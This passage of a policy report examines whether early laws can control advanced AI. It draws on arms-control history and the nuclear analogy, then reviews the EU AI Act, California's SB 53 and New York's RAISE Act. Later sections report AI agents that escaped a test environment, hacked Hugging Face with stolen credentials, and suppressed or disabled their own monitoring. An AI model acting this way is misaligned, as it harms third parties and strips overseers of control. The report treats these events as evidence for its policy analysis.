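| Short-lived, or collapsed later | 6 | Bombs from balloons, sizes of navies, missile defences |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, submarine warfare, bombing undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient rules on arrows and concealed weapons |

Scharre and Lamberth count at least some success in 29 (71 percent) of the 41 arms control attempts with a known outcome. That is not the chance that a new treaty would change anyone's behaviour, because they count restraint whether or not a treaty caused it. They treat bans on weapons in space and on the moon as separate successes, although both come from the same 1967 treaty and hardly anyone had a use for weapons on the moon. They also call the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", although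 one exception was the huge Soviet programme. Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable effect for security treaties because the studies they combined tried to estimate a treaty's own effect, which is much harder to show than restraint.

The survey is more useful for its explanation of why some attempts last. Scharre and Lamberth divide the causes into desirability and feasibility. A ban is desirable to governments if the weapon has little military value and seems either horrible or likely to upset the political or military balance. It is feasible if the rule is clear, armies can follow it, others can see whether they do, and few countries have to agree. They conclude that military value matters most, as the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof had from earlier cases. All four draw on much the same history, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

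Complete bans have usually lasted longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, since armies at war tend to stretch the exceptions. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make little or no difference. Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of retaliation in kind does more than legal status to restrain armies. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could have retaliated with gas. Such fear would do little to restrain a government that expected advanced AI to give it a decisive lead, because its rivals might never get the chance to retaliate.

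Japan's restriction of firearms was among the longest-lasting. In 1607 the Tokugawa government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city, where it soon put them on salaries and approved almost no orders but its own. Gun production stayed very low for about 250 years. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, its guns fired 64-pound shot, while Japan's coastal cannon fired shot of six to eight pounds. Japan then rearmed quickly. The case strongly supports Veloso's argument, because Japan kept guns rare for longer than any modern treaty has existed but was defenceless when a country that had not restricted them arrived.

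Scharre and Lamberth argue that a weapon is easier to regulate before it exists in that no army depends on it yet. But nobody knows how useful or terrible it will be, and a detailed rule probably won't fit the technology as it develops. They recommend rules about a weapon's intended purpose, like the one on lasers. Such rules still apply as the technology changes, but it is hard to verify what something is for, as the biological weapons treaty shows. Compliance would also be hard to verify for AI, because a government could change a system's software soon after the inspectors left.

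Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies but not limit their development. The laser protocol is consistent with this, since it lets countries develop the weapons it forbids them to use. If Péczeli is right, a treaty could make military AI somewhat safer but would not stop anyone from building advanced AI.

### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

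Studies of treaties don't cover restraint that happens without a treaty. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has collected cases in which someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology and did not. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives estimates for the three cases that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held people back |
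|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles that reflect sunlight | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Accidents, and local protests that became national movements |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic | Medical ethics boards |

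According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, social norms were powerful in all three cases, especially when regulators could back them up. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Limits on use also slowed improvement. After about 1970, for example, engineers built fewer nuclear plants and so learned less about building them cheaply. Human cloning followed a similar course.

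Scientists are especially influential while a field is small, but a norm they keep can be fragile enough for one respected person to undo. For decades climate researchers largely avoided geoengineering. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. AI is also long past that early stage. It has a large body of research, and many people have built careers on it.

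These cases are weaker evidence of resisted temptation than the dollar figures suggest. AI Impacts concedes that it's often unclear who would have received the money. A vaccine that arrives a month earlier saves many lives, but its manufacturer may earn little more. Companies can sell AI directly, so their temptation is stronger. Another weakness is how the cases were chosen. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* says the researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then chose a promising one to study. Cases chosen this way can show that restraint is possible, but not how common it is.

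*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, gives a larger and more varied list, which includes radioactive "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a proposed bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It also notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered. In England, the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed mechanised sawmills deterred people from building them for centuries.

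Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, while an unbuilt machine becomes a footnote. They may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. An example with invented numbers shows how large this bias could be. Suppose inventors propose 100 dangerous technologies, build 60 and abandon 40. If historians remember 90 percent of those built but only 25 percent of those abandoned, they will know of 54 and 10, and restraint will seem to have happened in

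10 ÷ 64 ≈ 16 percent

of cases, when the true figure is 40 percent. But some abandoned ideas really were hopeless. If 20 of the 40 would never have worked, people held back from 20 of the 80 workable technologies, or 25 percent. Both corrections matter, and nobody knows the real numbers for either.

Maas has counted about 160 candidate cases but says that many need much more analysis. It is often unclear why people abandoned a technology. His essay attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to a view of petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries' limits are at least as good an explanation. In his account, people more easily abandoned technologies that took a long time to develop and brought no profit along the way, that a single institution controlled, or that the public disliked. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

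Heninger is more hopeful about early action in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. He argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. Few countries have the capital, skills and institutions to innovate, but many can copy a finished design, as the Soviet Union did with the American bomb. This supports the premise that early rules are easier to impose, provided the innovating countries adopt them.

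### Forty-three works on AI and nuclear history

Nuclear history is the most common source of lessons for controlling AI. Hatz reviewed the research that uses it by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, and then following up references. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on nuclear history, institutions or strategy. Hatz left out works that said too little about a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI. Forty-three remained, and she sorted them into four problem areas:

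- The early development of a powerful technology, including secrecy and the Baruch Plan.
- International security, including arms races and deterrence.
- International institutions and agreements, often with the International Atomic Energy Agency as the model.
- Safety regulation within a country, with lessons from nuclear power plants.

One proposal adapts nuclear deterrence by having rival powers threaten to attack each other's AI infrastructure if either tries to dominate with superintelligence. Other researchers suggest requiring AI developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed limit, as nuclear plant operators must.

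Hatz lists many differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon is one kind of military device. AI is software, develops faster and comes mainly from private companies, whereas governments controlled the first nuclear programmes. Experts disagree more about AI's dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. AI chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for inspectors to detect. And unlike a bomb, a trained model can be copied once someone releases it.

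Hatz still thinks the nuclear comparison can be useful without close similarity. Researchers can use concepts such as deterrence to describe how AI differs. They can also learn which mistakes to avoid, and they learn something even when they find that a nuclear method would not work for AI. The comparison also makes ambitious ideas respectable, since serious people proposed international ownership of uranium mines in 1946.

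This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that a nuclear-style law would work for AI. A concept can help to frame a question without answering it, and a government may take a bold proposal seriously and still be wrong to adopt it. Using history as a warning also requires some similarity between the cases. The Baruch Plan is a warning about AI treaties only if today's governments would distrust a rival's lead as Stalin did. The number of works does not show how good the analogy is either, because the selection rules favour writers who found a lesson in it.

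### How the choice of analogy affects the conclusion

The technology people compare AI with largely determines what they conclude about controlling it. Advocates of restraint often compare it with nuclear weapons. Writing for RUSI, a defence institute in London, former British defence secretary Des Browne argues for a ban on superintelligence because humanity has been lucky so far with nuclear weapons and cannot count on the same luck with AI beyond its control (Browne, 2026). People who doubt that governments can control AI tend to compare it with electricity or the internet.

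| Compared with | What is similar | What is different | Usual conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The atomic bomb | Possible catastrophe, and a physical input that few can make | AI has many harmless uses | Strict limits before it spreads |
| Electricity | Useful in almost every industry | A power station does not plan towards a goal | Rules for particular uses |
| The internet | Private firms spread it quickly across borders | Most failures are local or reversible | Few early rules, with corrections later |
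| Tobacco and oil | Companies know more than the government | The harm was already happening | Early disclosure rules |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the last two comparisons, along with other consumer products. It says that oil and tobacco companies misrepresented important data while governments were deciding what to do, and it stresses early action and public transparency. It adds that AI companies do not necessarily have the same motives. The report might well have recommended inspectors if it had started by comparing AI to uranium.

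The same analogy can support opposite conclusions. Russell used the internal combustion engine to suggest that an early law could have helped. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI with the same engine, and with electricity, to explain why governments could not ban all military AI. They say such a ban would be like promising in the late nineteenth century to fight without any industrial technology. But they point out that governments tried to restrict particular industrial weapons and sometimes succeeded. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the law would forbid. AI in general is a lot like electricity, but a system able to take power from humans could be dangerous in a way that electricity is not.

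Some supporters of a ban choose everyday examples instead. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, mentions American drug approval, housing rules and the decline of nuclear power. These examples show that governments can obstruct even a useful technology for decades. But they all involve national rules, and France kept building reactors while the United States largely stopped.

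RAND, an American research institute, notes that people already use analogies for AI to justify particular kinds of regulation. It compares AI with four technologies (nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering), which at least makes it harder to base conclusions on just one of them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) says that officials often learn well from analogies but argues that AI fits none of the familiar ones well. It proposes treating AI systems as actors in society rather than as tools, which is itself another analogy.

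### What a fair sample would need

To test early legislation fairly, researchers would have to choose cases before looking at how they turned out. They could take a fixed set of old sources, such as parliamentary debates and scientific journals from certain years, and list every technology that someone warned would cause great harm. The list would include false alarms, warnings that legislators ignored and inventions that nobody built. A list made from memory will have too many well-known cases, such as bombs, and too few obscure ones, such as sawmills.

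Researchers would also have to record how much governments and companies wanted each technology before the law, ideally measured by their spending, and define success as a change from what would probably have happened without the law. Closely related cases should not count as fully independent. For example, the same two governments negotiated most of the Cold War missile treaties. It would help if the people judging the outcomes did not know which theory they were testing.

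A sample of cases that resembled advanced AI in military value and commercial demand would still be small. If it contained ten independent cases and the law worked in seven, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 35 to 93 percent, so the law might usually fail or almost always work. Finding even ten such cases would be difficult, since no earlier technology could pursue goals of its own against the people who made it. The historical record also cannot include a technology that wiped out humanity, because nobody would have survived to record it.

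## The first AI laws and how they have aged

Since 2024 the European Union (EU) and several American states have enacted laws on the most capable AI models, so readers can now judge early AI legislation directly as well as by analogy. The European and Californian laws both mention the danger of a model escaping its developer's control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another company's servers. The attack is a test of whether legislators had written rules for the kind of event that actually happens.

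### The European proposal of 2021

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal regulated AI mainly according to its use. It banned a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set detailed duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. Most other AI faced few or no new duties.

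The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can screen job applicants, mark exams and write software. The developer of such a model may not know how customers will use it. The main duties would have fallen on whoever sold the model for a high-risk use, usually a company that could not inspect or retrain it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The member states had already noticed that the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI. They had been drafting some for about a year, but their joint position of December 2022 left the details for later. The European Parliament added duties for the developers of such models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect their own AI companies. Negotiators agreed on binding rules in December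 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The Commission wrote its proposal too early to anticipate the most important kind of AI, but because a bill was already under way, legislators needed only about a year after ChatGPT to agree on a new chapter. The US Congress had no such bill to amend. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* that a comprehensive federal AI bill had still not passed in November 2026, even with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. This contrast modestly supports starting early, even with a flawed draft.

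### What the AI Act requires when a model might escape

The strictest rules in the new chapter apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. For Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released in July 2024, this gives

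6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

which is almost four times the threshold. When negotiators chose the number, it probably covered only GPT-4 and Google's first Gemini. A fixed number becomes a worse guide as better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, but the Commission can change it without a new Act. It can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model is safe enough to leave out.

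Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act mentions loss of control only in its introductory recitals, which list models that copy themselves and problems with keeping a model aligned with human intentions. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 goes into more detail. It names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and defines it as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and must not go ahead if a model exceeds that level. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights (its parameters) out of the company.

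The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are serious powers, but the Commission has had them for only four months.

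Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* notes that the Act applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. That partly answers Veloso's question about the rest of the world, since few large developers want to give up European customers. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. The research exemption matters because a system able to take power from humans might first try to do so in its developer's laboratory. The code asks signatories to assess risks during development too, but it is doubtful that the Act covers a model that never goes on sale.

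### The Digital Omnibus

The rules on high-risk uses, the oldest part of the design, have had the most trouble. They were due to start applying to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a wider package on digital rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline.

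| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, in hiring or policing for example | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of child abuse | None | 2 December 2026 |

If the new dates hold, the first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Some duties will never apply in their original form. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* says that legislators exempted AI in machinery from having to meet two sets of rules after lobbying by German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the companies Siemens and ASML.

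The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause. This is right about the danger of losing control of an AI, because the amendment left the duties on the most capable models in place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, among the main changes. The rules that legislators added late are now in force, while most of the original ones do not yet apply.

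The new ban covers both making such systems available and using them, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Legislators added it after xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026. This is the method Veloso recommended. Within a year of the harm appearing, the EU had banned the use that caused it and left the underlying technology alone. Victims suffered real harm in the meantime, but that harm did not prevent legislators from acting.

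### California's vetoed bill and its replacement

Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so its laws matter more than those of most states. In 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required developers to have a yearly outside audit from 2026.

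Legislators knew what kind of danger the bill was meant to prevent. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a statement from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that losing control of autonomous systems could result in human extinction. The state Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. In effect, he preferred the approach of the 2021 European proposal, which the EU had just found insufficient.

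Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Tech companies had lobbied to weaken it, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A large developer must do the following about a model that might escape its control:

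- Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework has to cover the danger that a model the company uses internally gets around its oversight.
- Publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
- Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

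The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger. It does not require a shutdown switch or official approval of a model. The developer decides which risks are acceptable. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own rules, misleading the public or failing to report, but only the attorney general can sue for this fine. Smaller developers of such models must also report incidents, but the fine does not apply to them.

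*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", which is a new form of Collingridge's dilemma. The law requires companies to produce evidence so that legislators can write better laws later. The state's technology department must also review the law's definitions every year, although only the legislature can change them. This is a reasonable answer to the dilemma if the law collects the right evidence.

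### The attack on Hugging Face

The first major test was discouraging. OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that one of its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California's later lawsuit, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

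*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definitions help explain this conclusion. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

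Legislators named this danger in the statute but expected its first serious sign to be an injury. A warning is most useful when nobody has been hurt, because people can still act on it, so a law meant to gather evidence should have required a report on this incident. The 15-day reporting limit is also weak because it runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, which gives a company more time if it monitors its models badly.

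Wiener told Mission Local that passing over the earlier bill, SB 1047, had been a mistake. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. Its shutdown requirement would have been of little use to a company that did not know its agents had escaped, though an outside auditor might have noticed the poor monitoring.

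A later discovery may fit SB 53 better. According to Boone's account of the state's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents deceived OpenAI outside a test, their behaviour could fall under the rule on deception. The state would also have to show that the behaviour materially increased the risk of catastrophe, which is hard to prove before a catastrophe happens.

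### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that this version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

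The first version of New York's frontier AI law would have forbidden large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version closely follows California's SB 53 and mainly requires developers to publish their own safety frameworks and comply with them. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists some additions, including rules on responding to incidents and disclosing who owns the company. The state's financial regulator can write further rules, so the details can change without new legislation. That power may prove more useful than anything else in the statute if the regulator hires people who understand AI.

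Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the Act's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, while AlgeriaTech reports $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AlgeriaTech's figures are probably right, because Hochul's office announced the same ones when she first signed the Act. The bill the legislature passed had allowed fines ten times as high.

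| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Over 10²⁵, or designated | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Main duty before an escape | Assess and reduce the risk | Be able to shut down, and release nothing unreasonably dangerous | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Time to report an incident | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
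| Highest penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year and spends $500 million on the computing power to train a model. The EU could fine it up to $600 million for a first violation. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat, and SB 53 allows up to $1 million. The SB 53 fine is 0.005 percent of the company's revenue, probably a smaller share than the speeding motorist in Kent paid out of his income in fine and costs in 1896. Any deterrent effect therefore has to come mostly from bad publicity.

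Illinois has enacted a third law of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The states have copied one another quickly, which spreads SB 53's weaknesses along with its strengths. If the other two laws adopted SB 53's definition of an incident unchanged, a repeat of the July attack could go unreported in all three states.

### Attempts to override the state laws

The federal government has tried to restrain state AI laws before passing a comprehensive law of its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order against state rules he considered burdensome. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo to staff dated 9 January, announces a new unit to carry out the policy and quotes Trump's complaint that separate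 state rules create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

The government's first target was a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, although the unit's name suggests a direct threat to SB 53. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), this was the only state law the executive order had singled out. The department's argument is about equal treatment, so even a victory would have little bearing on rules about catastrophic risk.

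Congress could do more, because a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In return, the leading developers would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and that labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

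The exchange could be a good one for preventing a loss of control over AI. Regular audits would check a company's conduct, while SB 53 relies mostly on the company's own account of it. A national rule would also reach developers in every state. But Congress might freeze the state laws and then enforce the audits weakly, leaving nothing to fall back on for three years. SB 53 already gives way to any federal law that overrides it, and it lets California accept federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own. California also bars its cities and counties from regulating how developers manage catastrophic risk.

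The dispute remains open. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 29 November 2026) reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had fought every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025. The group's main legal point, that a president cannot cancel a state law by order, is sound. But companies deciding how much to spend on complying with state laws still have to guess how long those laws will last.

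### A parliamentary verdict in Britain

Britain has no general AI statute. On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that existing law was poorly equipped to prevent or respond to the risks AI poses to human rights. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee said that British laws apply mainly once AI is in use, and place responsibility on users rather than designers. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block one that is too dangerous. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has no statutory powers and depends on developers' cooperation. So a developer in Britain whose model might escape has no specific duty to tell the institute or let it examine the model.

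The committee wants a single regulator with power to punish, prior approval for some high-risk systems, and duties at every stage from design to use. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that the current approach to AI was fit for purpose "nowhere in the world", and that protection could not wait until the risks became reality. His first claim is fair if it means that no one has yet shown that a law can control a system during development, but too sweeping if it means that no country has any useful rule, since the EU can order a dangerous model off the market.

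The committee's plan to sort AI into levels of risk resembles the part of the European Act that has been delayed the most. Britain could avoid some of that trouble by starting with rules for the few developers of the strongest models, which the EU added last. However, the committee was concerned mainly with people's rights when AI makes decisions about them, which leads naturally to rules for particular uses.

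### Whether any rule has changed a developer's conduct

Brooks's test for a law was whether it changes at least one person's behaviour. The California legislature recorded in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the existence of these frameworks doesn't show that the law passed this test. The law added a penalty for ignoring them, which gives a company a reason to keep its promises but also a reason to promise less.

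In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, SB 53, the California law, failed to make OpenAI comply with one of its simplest requirements.

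OpenAI did change after the attack on Hugging Face. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that it had strengthened safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also asked the state to strengthen that law, which it had opposed. An embarrassing failure and a state investigation explain these changes better than a statute that did not cover the attack.

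The state sued OpenAI on 16 November in a complaint that cites the law on unfair competition and a rule on public nuisances from 1872. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from risky ones. It alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Four days before the state sued, campaign groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

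Old, general laws have thus given California a stronger response than the law it wrote for AI. They apply because they forbid a kind of harm, whatever machine causes it, much as the 1972 ban on biological weapons covers germs that nobody had made at the time. This supports Veloso's advice to act once a problem occurs. But the state could sue only because the agents went no further than hacking and left the courts able to act.

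SB 53 may have had effects that outsiders cannot see. Developers send their assessments of internal risk to the state in confidence, and the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. An official who reads a worrying summary might persuade a company to delay a model without anyone else knowing. The Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly incident figures starting in 2027, but it will combine them and remove the names, so readers will not be able to tell which developers changed their practices.

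## Bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain

In September 2026 legislators in Washington and London introduced bills that would forbid anyone to build superintelligence. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links both bills to rising fear that powerful systems will escape human control. Existing AI laws mostly require developers to assess risks and report incidents, whereas these bills would send people to prison for developing the technology. Neither is likely to pass soon, but their sponsors had to specify what the law would forbid and whom it would bind, which Russell's examples left open in 2015.

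### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate). The announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The bill would ban any system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the first covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second covers a system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, set a lower bar by including systems that only match human performance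 across "a broad range" of tasks. The change was sensible, because a court might have found that the earlier wording covered systems already on sale.

The bill also forbids precursor capabilities, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These are traits that could lead to superintelligence, and Reason, a libertarian American magazine, counts six in the text. Going by that article, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Common Dreams, they include the ability to:

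- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- override a command to shut down
- modify its own functions

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including inside the company that built it.

A separate pause would apply to advanced AI, which the bill defines as any system that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The European AI Act imposes extra duties at the same threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 passed it in 2024, so the American pause would stop work even on new models weaker than those people already use. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Its length would depend on hiring and budgets, so a government that disliked the department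 and left it short of staff would prolong the pause, perhaps without meaning to.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

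People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The United States would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence and use policies such as export controls to stop others abroad from building it.

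### The British bill

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs Parliament's human rights committee, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, wrote the bill and published it the day before. The details below come from ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ in places from the version before Parliament.

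The draft defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare AI with human intelligence. It is close to the meaning of advanced AI in this report, a system able to take decisive power from humans. Developing one intentionally or recklessly would be a crime, as would deploying or operating one.

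Since such a system would be very hard to stop once it existed, the draft also restricts what would lead to it.

- Resources, which at first means compute. The Home Secretary could require large suppliers to record who uses their computing power, how much they use and for what purpose. All suppliers would have to report suspicious use, much as banks report suspicious payments.
- Skills, of which there are four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding behaviour that improves these skills.
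- Accelerants, which at first means automated AI research. Anyone who intentionally worked on it would commit a crime.

The Home Secretary could add to each list by regulation. Adding skills or accelerants would need Parliament's approval, but not a new Act. The British cloning law of 1990 could not be extended this way when scientists found a method it had not named.

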